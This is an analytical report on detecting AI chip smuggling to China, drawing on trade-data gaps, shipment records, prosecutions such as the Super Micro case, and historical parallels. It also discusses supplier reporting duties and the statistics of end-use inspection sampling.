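Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. They are promising for detecting chip smuggling because the exporter has more reason to lie than the importer. An exporter in Malaysia may want to hide a shipment of servers from Malaysian and American officials, but the importer has much less to hide from Chinese customs because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China.

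Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis that Epoch AI published in September 2026, made this comparison for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports:

$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

Converting that value into a number of chips requires a price per chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an earlier study of smuggling cases, gives values and chip counts that imply three plausible prices. The first comes from 10,000 H100s worth $250 million that the company Aperia allegedly diverted. The second comes from $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro, in which about half the chips were B200s. The third is a black-market price, based on reports that smugglers moved $1 billion worth of chips between April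 and July 2025.

| Price basis | Price per chip, including its share of the server | Chips in $3.2 billion | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in the Aperia case | $25,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Mixed chips in the Super Micro case | $31,000 | 102,000 | 180,000 |
| Mixed chips on the Chinese black market | $42,000 | 77,000 | 141,000 |

If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, which is a large assumption, it would represent 77,000 to 128,000 chips, or 128,000 to 180,000 H100e. That is roughly a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025. The black-market price may be the most suitable for this estimate, because an importer would normally declare what it paid, including the smugglers' mark-up.

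### Innocent explanations for the gap

Timing can explain very little of the gap. A server that leaves Malaysia on 30 December may enter China's records in January, but over two years such delays affect the totals only at the beginning and end of the period. Even a full month's delay would explain only about $160 million, the monthly average of China's imports.

Valuation matters somewhat more. Import figures are usually a few per cent higher than export figures because they include freight and insurance. Middlemen's mark-ups can add more, since Epoch AI reports that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Servers that left Malaysia at $0.6 billion might therefore have entered China at $1.2 billion. Allowing for that and for a month's delay would still leave about $2.4 billion unexplained.

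The way customs offices record origin could explain much more of the gap between two countries' trade figures. They normally list an import under the country where the goods were made, but an export under the country where they are going. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells it to a firm in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Both entries are correct, but China's recorded imports from Malaysia then exceed Malaysia's recorded exports to China by the server's entire value.

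Such a trade could have been legal and large. Malaysia has server factories, and until April 2025 Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China without a licence. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. If Malaysian factories had built a fifth of those chips into servers shipped through Hong Kong, legal sales alone could account for the gap.

The origin rule also complicates the smuggling explanation. A server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Kuala Lumpur should appear in Chinese statistics as an import from Taiwan. It would appear under Malaysia only if the importer declared the wrong origin, perhaps because the forwarder's new papers listed Malaysia. Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by country of origin, so an analyst could check the value of Malaysian servers it re-exported to the mainland. If that value were near $3 billion, ordinary re-exports could explain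 the gap. A very small value would make smuggling much more likely.

Malaysia's export totals include re-exports, so they should contain servers that entered the country and later left it. They generally exclude goods that only pass through on the way to another country, so servers transferred between planes in the airport's free zone can be missing from the totals even if the statisticians make no mistake. The trade may still be illegal, since customs officers found the June and October 2026 servers in this zone.

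Exporters and importers may also have chosen different tariff codes for the same goods. If Malaysian firms filed servers as computer parts, the missing exports would be counted in Malaysia's much larger electronics trade with China. Firms could do this innocently or to hide smuggling.

Timing, freight and mark-ups can't explain a gap this big, but origin and transit could in principle explain most of it. Juniewicz calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, which is about as strong a claim as two national totals can support. The gap is a good reason to examine the Malaysian route closely, but it sets neither a lower nor an upper bound on smuggling, because some or all of the servers may have been legal, and because it misses chips that entered China through other countries or under false descriptions at both ends.

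### Shipments and tenders that name the chip

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, started from individual documents. In September 2026 it reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, which would buy between 320 and 540 chips at the prices above. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

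The method depends on matching the goods a middleman receives with the goods it sends on. In earlier work with The New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips and had also shipped out similar hardware. All Eyes on Wagner (2025) used export records to trace six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. One route ran from a Vietnamese firm called Etron to a firm of the same name in Suzhou. The shared name suggests that the companies were related, a possible link that national trade totals could not have shown.

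In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS also examined what Chinese institutions said they were buying. It found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. According to the report, buyers often included the chips in large contracts for many other products, and regional resellers without an established Nvidia licence handled many of the sales. One contract, for four A100s for a state-owned telecommunications institute, went to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

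These documents are stronger evidence of who wanted the chips than of when the chips entered China. A reseller could have imported A100s before the United States restricted them in October 2022 and kept them in stock. The same applies to A800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Shanghai Maritime University's request for two A800s was still an open tender, so it shows that the university intended to buy the chips, not that it received them.

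The Malaysia gap is about 240 times the value of all the shipments C4ADS found. This is partly because shipment records are available for only some countries, while national totals include every declared consignment. But the main reason is that the two methods count different things. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so its total would exclude a crate declared as "computer components". This method mostly catches exporters who were careless or saw no reason to hide. The server statistics overcount because they include every machine under the code, whether or not it holds a restricted chip.

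C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and other evidence strongly supports this. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were worth nearly as much as all 50 shipments combined. The true figure for the Malaysian route may be anywhere from a few hundred chips to the large numbers in the table, and neither method can narrow that range much.

### ALX, Earthmade and Keelung

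Criminal investigators can obtain the private papers that researchers lack. Prosecutors in California charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Their company, ALX Solutions, bought servers from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024, and its orders named customers in Singapore and Japan. More than 20 shipments instead went to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, and a company in China paid ALX $1 million in January 2024, according to the news site Tech.az.

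FATF's warning signs include a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, but the sellers' papers would not have looked obviously suspicious. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes a Los Angeles case, apparently this one, in which shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore looked valid when they left the United States. Prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time.

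The accounts of ALX also differ on quantity. Tech.az gives more than 200 H100s, while Epoch AI's case list gives about 1,600. The second number is eight times the first, and a standard H100 server holds eight chips, so Tech.az probably counted servers as chips. At $25,000 each, 200 chips would be worth $5 million and 1,600 chips $40 million, so only the larger number fits the prosecutors' "tens of millions". The same confusion can arise with any customs record that doesn't specify whether a quantity refers to machines, boards or chips.

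Greg Lui of Earthmade is accused of smuggling $300 million worth of servers to China. The servers contained controlled Nvidia components, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the prices used above, they would have held roughly 7,000 to 12,000 chips. If the allegation is true, the servers were worth more than 20 times as much as all the shipments in the C4ADS study combined.

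In Taiwan, the Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers with B300 chips, a newer model than the B200. It alleges that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips per server, that would be 592 chips, or about 1,350 H100e. An analyst who had only the order and assumed that every server reached China would have counted 1,040 chips, about three-quarters more than the alleged number.

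Although the three cases remain allegations, they show that the declared destination is often the least reliable entry in a shipping file, and that investigators learn more by following the goods to the next recipient. A waybill to Hong Kong does not prove that China was the final destination. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified Chinese companies that claim to sell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one says it gets them from Malaysia.

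### What Malaysia and Singapore have done

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. Customs officers can therefore stop a shipment without a permit before proving that it is going to China. They used the rule in October 2026 on the servers, which had arrived from one Asian country and were about to leave for another. Most of the Malaysia gap arose before the rule or during its first months, so later trade data should show whether the rule has had any effect.

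Malaysia still requires no licence to import the chips, and its data centres do not have to disclose their end users (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Officials therefore have no complete list of chips that entered the country to compare with the permits for those that left. They could try to build one from import declarations, but the tariff codes would not distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones.

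In November 2026, a scandal drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. C4ADS estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said on 10 November that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country.

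Singapore has relied on criminal law, as in the server fraud case of February 2025. It also investigated Megaspeed that year, but said on 12 November 2026 that it had "received limited information or assistance" from its American counterparts. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the next day that Malaysia had received no formal request about the company from Singapore or the United States, but would cooperate. An investigator in any one of these countries would need the others' customs files to follow a server from its first buyer to its last known recipient.

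## Getting reports from manufacturers and distributors

Customs files describe goods already sold. The manufacturer usually hears from the buyer weeks or months earlier, when the buyer asks for a price and the manufacturer asks what the goods are for. If the manufacturer reports the enquiry, a government can still stop the sale and may learn of a programme that has not yet managed to buy anything.

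### What a seller notices

In the Chengdu example, the front company asks a manufacturer in Taiwan for 64 servers. That is an ordinary order for a data centre but a strange one for a firm with a rented office and no other customers. The manufacturer's engineers will ask how much power the hall in Johor can supply to each rack, how it cools the racks and what network will connect the servers. A real operator will already have settled these points, because they determine which servers it can use. An agent who only means to forward the crates has to invent the answers or get them from Chengdu. The sales manager can also telephone the data centre and ask whether it is expecting the servers.

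The best-documented conversations of this kind took place in Germany in the 1980s. After the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's account of its nuclear purchases against suppliers' records, so an unusual amount about them is public. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001) describes how Iraq's commercial attaché in Bonn took a list of equipment for making nuclear weapons to several German companies. The companies asked so many questions about the equipment's purpose and specifications that he suggested the weapons programme send its own people.

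Two of them met representatives of Leybold and Degussa, two leading German suppliers, at the Iraqi embassy in 1987. They asked for a foundry to melt and shape tungsten, but they wanted it for uranium. Khidir Hamza, who led the Iraqi delegation but stayed out of sight, later said that the companies' representatives had openly told his team they knew the equipment wasn't for peaceful purposes. According to him, they even helped think of cover stories. The companies then bid about $120 million for the foundry, or $200 million including the buildings. Leybold had told the Iraqis it was in financial difficulty. If Hamza's account is right, the sellers recognised that the order was suspect and pursued it anyway.

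Buyers also learn to prepare for questions. In 1989, 22 members of Iraq's centrifuge programme took a course at Interatom, a German company that built centrifuge plants. They asked for vacuum training outside the range that centrifuges use, pretended to be disappointed when Interatom couldn't provide it, then accepted the training they had wanted all along. One Interatom official became suspicious, but he raised his suspicions with one of the Iraqi leaders, who told his colleagues to be more careful.

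An order can also be too small to attract attention. Iraq wanted components for 50 test centrifuges and gave drawings of individual parts to four firms in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Some of the firms had sold Iraq machine tools, and the parts were supposedly samples to check that the tools worked. Other orders were suspiciously large for the supplier. H&H Metalform, a German firm of seven people with annual sales of about a million marks, received a 27.4 million mark contract for machines to make missile tubes, including 7 million marks of profit. When the banks refused to finance the work, an Iraqi state company lent H&H the money and took a half share in the firm. The profit, the loan and the Iraqi stake left H&H with little reason to report its customer.

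### Why refused enquiries matter

Iraq rejected the foundry bid, partly because its reviewers feared that German staff on the site would expose the project. From 1989 it used the bid as a guide for buying the same equipment piecemeal in several countries. A firm that sold Iraq one furnace in 1989 would have seen much less than Leybold and Degussa saw in 1987. A report from either company about the failed deal would therefore have been more useful than most later export records.

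Governments rarely learn of a refused enquiry unless the firm reports it. Nobody applies for an export licence for a sale that isn't going ahead, and no customs office or bank has a record of it. Meanwhile, the buyer can try another firm.

Suppose a front company approaches five server makers in turn, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. If the firms keep their refusals to themselves, the chance that at least one of them sells is:

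1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent

If every refusal led to a warning that all the other firms received in time and heeded, the buyer would have only one real attempt, with a 20 per cent chance of success. If firms reported half of their refusals, the chance would be about 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a buyer who changes names between attempts would have a better chance. But they show why careful firms that don't share information may only delay a purchase.

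A refused enquiry is also evidence of what a programme still lacks. The CIA learned this by posing as a seller, and honest firms learn it whenever they turn down an order. But refused enquiries are poor evidence of how much the programme needs. If the Chengdu agent asks five manufacturers for 512 chips each and all five refuse, an analyst who adds up the reports will count demand for 2,560 chips when the buyer wants only 512.

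### Leybold and the IAEA's outreach programme

Albright reports that the revelations after the Gulf War led to arrests and prison sentences and embarrassed many German companies. Germany then tightened its law and required companies to set up strict internal export controls. Leybold went further by adopting a charter in the early 1990s that put non-proliferation ahead of sales, and it later became known for sharing suspicious enquiries with the authorities. Gotthard Lerch, the German in Khan's network, had once worked at Leybold, so the company had a long history to make up for. A vacuum equipment maker that cooperates is very useful to a government because its engineers know which combination of pumps and valves suits a centrifuge plant.

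After the exposure of Khan's network, the IAEA began asking firms for such reports as well. Georgia Tech's *Matti Tarvainen* page lists a talk on the agency's outreach programme for collecting trade data relevant to safeguards, its checks on nuclear material. With their government's agreement, companies voluntarily told the agency about suspicious enquiries, including those they had turned down. Analysts could then compare the enquiries with what the buyer's country had declared. If a request for vacuum pumps was unexplained, inspectors might ask about it on their next visit.

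The IAEA couldn't compel anyone to take part. It had access to a country's firms only if the government agreed, and the firms that cooperated had to trust it with their customers' names. The programme also depended on suppliers recognising when an order was for nuclear use. SCOPE's staff in Malaysia believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry, so they would have had nothing to report.

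### From the chip designer to the data centre

Server companies know what an AI server is for, but they often don't know who will use it. Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies that build servers, and the finished machines may change hands several times. The table shows a long version of the supply chain. Large cloud companies buy directly from the first or second company in it, which leaves fewer places for a false customer to enter.

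| Link in the chain | What it usually knows | How it can lose sight of the final user |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | The server maker, and the stated user of some large orders | It relies on what the server maker passes on |
| Server maker, such as Super Micro or Gigabyte | The direct buyer and the end-user form | The form names a front company |
| Distributor | The reseller and the delivery address | The reseller buys for stock, before it has a customer |
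| Reseller | Whoever placed the order | The buyer sells the servers on or forwards them |
| Data centre | The machines in its halls and the companies that rent them | A tenant rents on behalf of somebody else |

Suppliers most often lose track of the final user between the distributor and the reseller's customer. Resellers are small and numerous, and when one buys for stock, it has no final user to name yet. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) treats resellers as one of two main smuggling routes. Shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in various countries and re-export the chips.

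On the other route, smugglers set up a working cloud company, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip designers, and divert only some of the chips. Such a buyer can pass nearly every check a seller is likely to make, because it has a data hall and engineers who can discuss cooling. To catch it, the seller would have to return months later and count the servers.

Sometimes a seller knows its customer and still has no suspected violation to report. Chinese firms operating in the United States can freely buy advanced chips there, according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. A reporting system based on suspected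 violations would miss such purchases, though they would still matter to an analyst estimating how much compute Chinese companies control.

### The $62 million order for Thailand

In March 2026 US authorities arrested three men over an order that never shipped. Tommy Shad English ran an IT distributor in Georgia, Matthew Kelly ran a consultancy in New York, and Stanley Yi Zheng ran a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics. Prosecutors allege the men tried to buy servers from a Californian company for a customer in Thailand and send them on to China. The indictment doesn't name the server maker or the chipmaker, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* concludes from a model number on the purchase order that they were probably Super Micro and Nvidia.

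The order, dated 29 December 2023, was for 232 servers at $266,330 each, or $61,788,560 in total. At eight H100s per server, that would be 1,856 chips. The $170 million Thai order for 750 servers in October 2023 was probably an earlier stage of the same deal.

On 26 January 2024 the server maker replied that it was worried the machines would end up in China. Two clues were visible in the emails' address line, which omitted the Thai company supposedly buying the machines and included Zheng's company, which was based in China. The chip company also had to vet the order, and its employees raised their own suspicions. The server maker then put the order on hold and refunded English's partial payment.

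English tried again in April, asking the same server maker for 500 H100s and supplying a certificate that named a different Thai company as the end user. Nvidia told CRN that the men had failed its checks "despite several efforts" and had received no GPUs from it. If the first refusal had been in a shared file, English's name would have been a strong warning to another manufacturer, even though the new Thai company's name would have meant little.

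The companies' refusal kept the chips out of China, but according to the indictment, the investigation began with an anonymous email that BIS received in early 2024. The email, which gave investigators the names, said that English's company was trying to ship controlled equipment to China and included screenshots of his correspondence with Zheng. The sender must have had access to that correspondence and may have worked for one of the companies involved. Either company may also have reported the order, but nothing in CRN's account of the indictment suggests that one did.

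The case then took two years. In February 2026 border officers at Newark airport detained Kelly's phone, which held a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". Zheng had told the others in the group not to mention China. English had asked for written confirmation that nothing illegal was going on, and said he couldn't risk his partnership with the supplier. His lawyers may well cite that message as a sign of good faith. No seller could have seen these messages, so a company report would have given investigators a reason to look for such evidence but could not have replaced it.

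### TSMC and Sophgo

A chip designer without a factory sends its design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found that TSMC had made a die inside it, the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. TSMC matched the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. The US government put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

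TSMC told US officials in October 2024 that the chip rules might have been broken, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cites. A foundry is unusually well placed to make such a report because it has the complete design and can compare a customer's order with a product on the market in more detail than any distributor can. But TSMC had already delivered the dies. CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them, far more than most chip-smuggling cases involve.

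TSMC might have noticed earlier, because Sophgo's previous business was far too small to explain such large orders and the die resembled a known Huawei product. There were similar signs when a seven-person firm won a 27 million mark missile contract from Iraq.

Another Reuters report cited in the CNAS study said in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. BIS normally reduces penalties for companies that come forward, but a foundry that supplies a blacklisted company in bulk is unlikely to escape punishment altogether. The next manufacturer that finds its product in a device where it shouldn't be will have to weigh the chance of a reduced fine against the chance that nobody ever takes the device apart.

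### Nvidia's incentives

For years Nvidia said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and dismissed accounts of smuggling as "tall tales", according to FDD. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

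A company can truthfully say that it has no evidence of diversion if it has not looked very hard. Nvidia earns as much from a chip sold to a front company as from any other. If it discovers that the chip has gone to China, it may lose a customer and have to answer questions about earlier sales. US export rules treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as a form of knowledge. This should discourage companies from ignoring signs of diversion, but prosecutors find it hard to prove that a sales department deliberately avoided asking questions.

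Several points count in Nvidia's favor. It usually sells to server makers and can't search a warehouse in Johor. Its employees' suspicions helped to stop the Thai order. When demand exceeds supply, it doesn't need doubtful customers because it can sell the same chips to someone else. In that respect it is much better placed than Leybold was in 1987. Smuggling scandals also bring stricter laws, which could cost Nvidia more than it earns from a few front companies. A small reseller is more likely to be tempted, since a single order may be worth more than a year's ordinary business.

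The Thai case shows that Nvidia's checks can work, but a list of failed attempts can't show how many others succeeded. The checks also depend on honest server makers. A week before the Thai case became public, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro over $2.5 billion worth of servers. FDD called that alleged scheme a clear failure of industry self-policing. That seems fair to say of the server maker, but the evidence against Nvidia is thinner. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, did report in October that US officials had highlighted gaps in Nvidia's checks. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a House member had asked the government in August to enforce a Biden-era rule meant to make chipmakers vet their customers properly.

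Nvidia reorganised its compliance work in November 2026, after reports about its sales to Megaspeed. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*, wrote that the trade compliance team would report directly to Kress and that a new board committee would add oversight. Huang returned as chief executive later that month. On 30 November Nvidia said its first chief compliance officer, not yet hired, would report to him and the board instead of through a committee, as earlier planned.

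In AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, said that reporting to both is perfectly normal and that the important question was who could hire and dismiss the compliance officer and set their pay. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expected the post to be "more ceremonial than substantive". In EconoTimes' *Nvidia's compliance changes came too late, interview guest says*, a compliance specialist argued that companies can check who ends up using their chips even when the supply chain is hard to trace. Balfour's question is the most useful of these points, because a compliance officer who wants to refuse a large order will be arguing with people whose results depend on that order.

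### What Congress may require

The main pending law is the Chip Security Act. According to Faisal, it would make the Commerce Department set rules for following advanced AI chips after export, either by tracking their location or by monitoring inventories. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put it and two other China-related measures into the annual defence bill, a move Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The act was still a bill on 5 December, but it has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year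 for more than half a century.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to meet the draft's tracking requirement: facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves. A front company's statement is about as reliable as its end-user form, whereas a signal from the chip doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty in the same way.

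The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could do it. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its recent conduct fits Foster's account. It now requires cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying each chip's location. AsiaOne reports that the system tracks more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the world total.

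Another part of the act may matter more for supplier reporting. As introduced in May 2025, the act required exporters to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. If that clause survives in the defence bill, it will become risky for an exporter to say it has "no evidence of diversion" without checking.

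In April 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill for a whistleblower programme that would reward informants, but the bill isn't among the three measures that Scott cleared.

### Voluntary reports, mandatory reports and paid informants

CNAS also proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Unlike the reporting duty in the Chip Security Act, this would require an exporter to file whether or not anything looked wrong.

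| Method | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports of suspicious enquiries | Buyers' early attempts, including refused ones, and what they still need | Enquiries to firms that don't notice, don't care or want the sale |
| A duty to report known diversion | Cases a company has already discovered | Anything the company avoids finding out; refused enquiries |
| A duty to report every sale and transfer | The declared owner of each chip, and the last honest link in the chain | Transfers that smugglers don't declare |
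| Rewards for informants | Collusion inside companies, and what people said in private | Schemes whose members stay loyal or afraid |

Voluntary reports work best when the supplier has both expertise and a reason to help, as Leybold did after its embarrassment. They are cheap, and they may be the only way to learn about enquiries that firms turned down, unless the law specifically requires firms to report them. A duty to report suspicions, like the one banks have, would probably produce many more reports, but of lower quality.

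A register of every transfer would be more useful for a compute limit than any number of reported suspicions. An analyst could start with all the controlled chips that Nvidia sold and subtract those whose owners could account for them. The result would be the number of chips unaccounted for, including chips whose paperwork was lost as well as smuggled ones. For the Chengdu order, the register would list 512 chips, with serial numbers, as belonging to a company in Kuala Lumpur, and an inspector could go there and ask to see them.

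Paid informants can expose dishonest companies, whereas the other methods depend on companies being honest. Super Micro's own reports would not have exposed a scheme run by a co-founder who was determined to hide it, but a warehouse worker or an accountant might have. CNAS recommends as a model the programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Informants receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties, so CNAS calculates that their information helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion. CNAS thinks several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties above $200 million. At the same rates, an informant in such a case would earn at least $20 million.

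That reward is paid only if the violator can pay the fine. A server maker with offices in California can, but a front company in Kuala Lumpur will have nothing left by the time a court rules. A reward that grows with the penalty may also tempt an informant to wait until the smuggling is large enough to bring a bigger reward. A small fixed payment for a tip that leads to a seizure might work better for stopping shipments early.

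These reports may have no effect if the agency that receives them doesn't act. In November 2026, former officials alleged in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had failed to act on evidence. A source in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI. CNAS recommended letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. This would partly address the problem, because an informant whose tip BIS had ignored could take the evidence to court.

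## Checking whether the chips are where the buyer says they are

Suppose BIS does act on a report about the Malaysian front company in the Chengdu example. The company stated on its form that its 64 servers are running at a data centre in Johor, so an official can drive there and ask to see them. This visit is called an end-use check, and it tests whether exported goods are at the place and with the user named in the paperwork. It can settle the question in a morning, whereas payments and waybills give only indirect evidence. But the buyer usually knows that the official is coming. Prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers prepared for inspections using forklifts, a shuttle bus and thousands of fake servers.

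### Who visits and what they count

Before BIS decides on a licence, it may send someone to see whether the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods. After delivery, it may carry out a post-shipment verification to see whether the goods arrived and are still there. Export control officers posted to US embassies do much of this work, along with other embassy staff and agents who fly in from the United States. A manufacturer can also send its own auditors if its contract with the buyer allows it.

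None of these visitors can enter a building in Malaysia without permission. BIS needs the host government's consent and, in practice, the buyer's cooperation. Local police and customs officers do have search powers, so it helps to bring them along. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, if a government has not allowed a check within 60 days of a request, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it can put the company on its main trade blacklist. A cloud company that needs new chips every year will take that threat seriously, but a front company that has already forwarded its only order won't.

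The inspector should start from the manufacturer's records, because the buyer's inventory may omit whatever is missing. For the Chengdu order, the manufacturer would supply the serial numbers of 64 servers and the 512 chips inside them. The inspector checks the number on each server against this list and asks about any that are absent. A server away for repair should have a repair record, and if the operator has moved one to another hall, the inspector can go there. Numbers that appear twice, or that the manufacturer never issued, suggest copied labels.

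A server's label doesn't prove that its eight chips are still inside, because a technician can take out the baseboard that holds them and leave the labeled case behind. To count the chips, the inspector has to open the server, or switch it on and have its software list each processor with its serial number.

### How many servers to check

Nobody can open every server in a large data centre, so inspectors take a sample. If a share *m* of the servers is missing and the inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's list, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

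1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the servers are missing, each server picked has a 90 per cent chance of being present. The chance that all 29 picked are present is 0.9²⁹, or about 5 per cent, so a sample of 29 includes at least one missing server about 95 per cent of the time.

| Share of servers missing | Random picks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| Half | 5 |
| A tenth | 29 |
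| A hundredth | 299 |
| A thousandth | 2,995 |

The number of servers an inspector needs to check depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. A sample of 29 works as well for 500,000 servers as for 5,000. It works slightly better for a small group, because the inspector doesn't pick the same server twice. If six of the 64 servers in Johor were gone, a sample of 29 would include at least one missing server about 98 per cent of the time. In the Chengdu example all 64 are gone, so checking one is enough.

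If all 29 sampled servers turn up, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than a tenth of the stock is missing, but a tenth of a 100,000-chip holding is 10,000 chips. A sample this small also gives only a rough estimate of the share missing. If three of the 29 servers were absent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent. Small samples are therefore useful for deciding whether a buyer deserves a full investigation, but they are a poor way to estimate how many chips it has lost.

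Inspectors should also pick servers rather than individual chips, since smugglers move whole machines. If servers leave as complete units, checking 32 chips in four servers counts as only four picks, which gives a 34 per cent chance of finding a missing server when a tenth are gone.

All of this assumes that the inspector recognises a missing server as missing. Let *d* be the chance that he notices when somebody has put a fake in its place. The formula becomes:

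1 − (1 − *m* × *d*)ⁿ

If every server in the building is a fake and the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of spotting each fake he checks, checking 29 servers again gives him a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If he only reads labels, and the fakes carry genuine labels from servers that have left the building, his chance of spotting a fake, *d*, is zero, so he could check every server and find nothing wrong.

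The buyer has other ways to defeat the sample. With a few days' notice, it can borrow machines or show the same ones at two sites on successive days. If its staff choose which pallets to unwrap, the sample isn't random. If the inspector is on the buyer's side, the results can't be trusted at all. Prosecutors in New York say the people around one Super Micro customer used several of these methods.

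### The $2.5 billion Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with the Californian server maker Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and head of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The details below are allegations except where a plea has since confirmed them.

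The indictment identifies the customer only as Company-1, a business in Southeast Asia. It ordered servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, supposedly for its own use. Workers in the United States assembled many of them. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Super Micro shipped those servers to its own premises in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. No one had a licence to send them there. Company-1 was what prosecutors call a pass-through company, a front company with enough business to look like a major client. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that it was already Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, accounting for $99.7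 million in revenue. Over 2024 and 2025 it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

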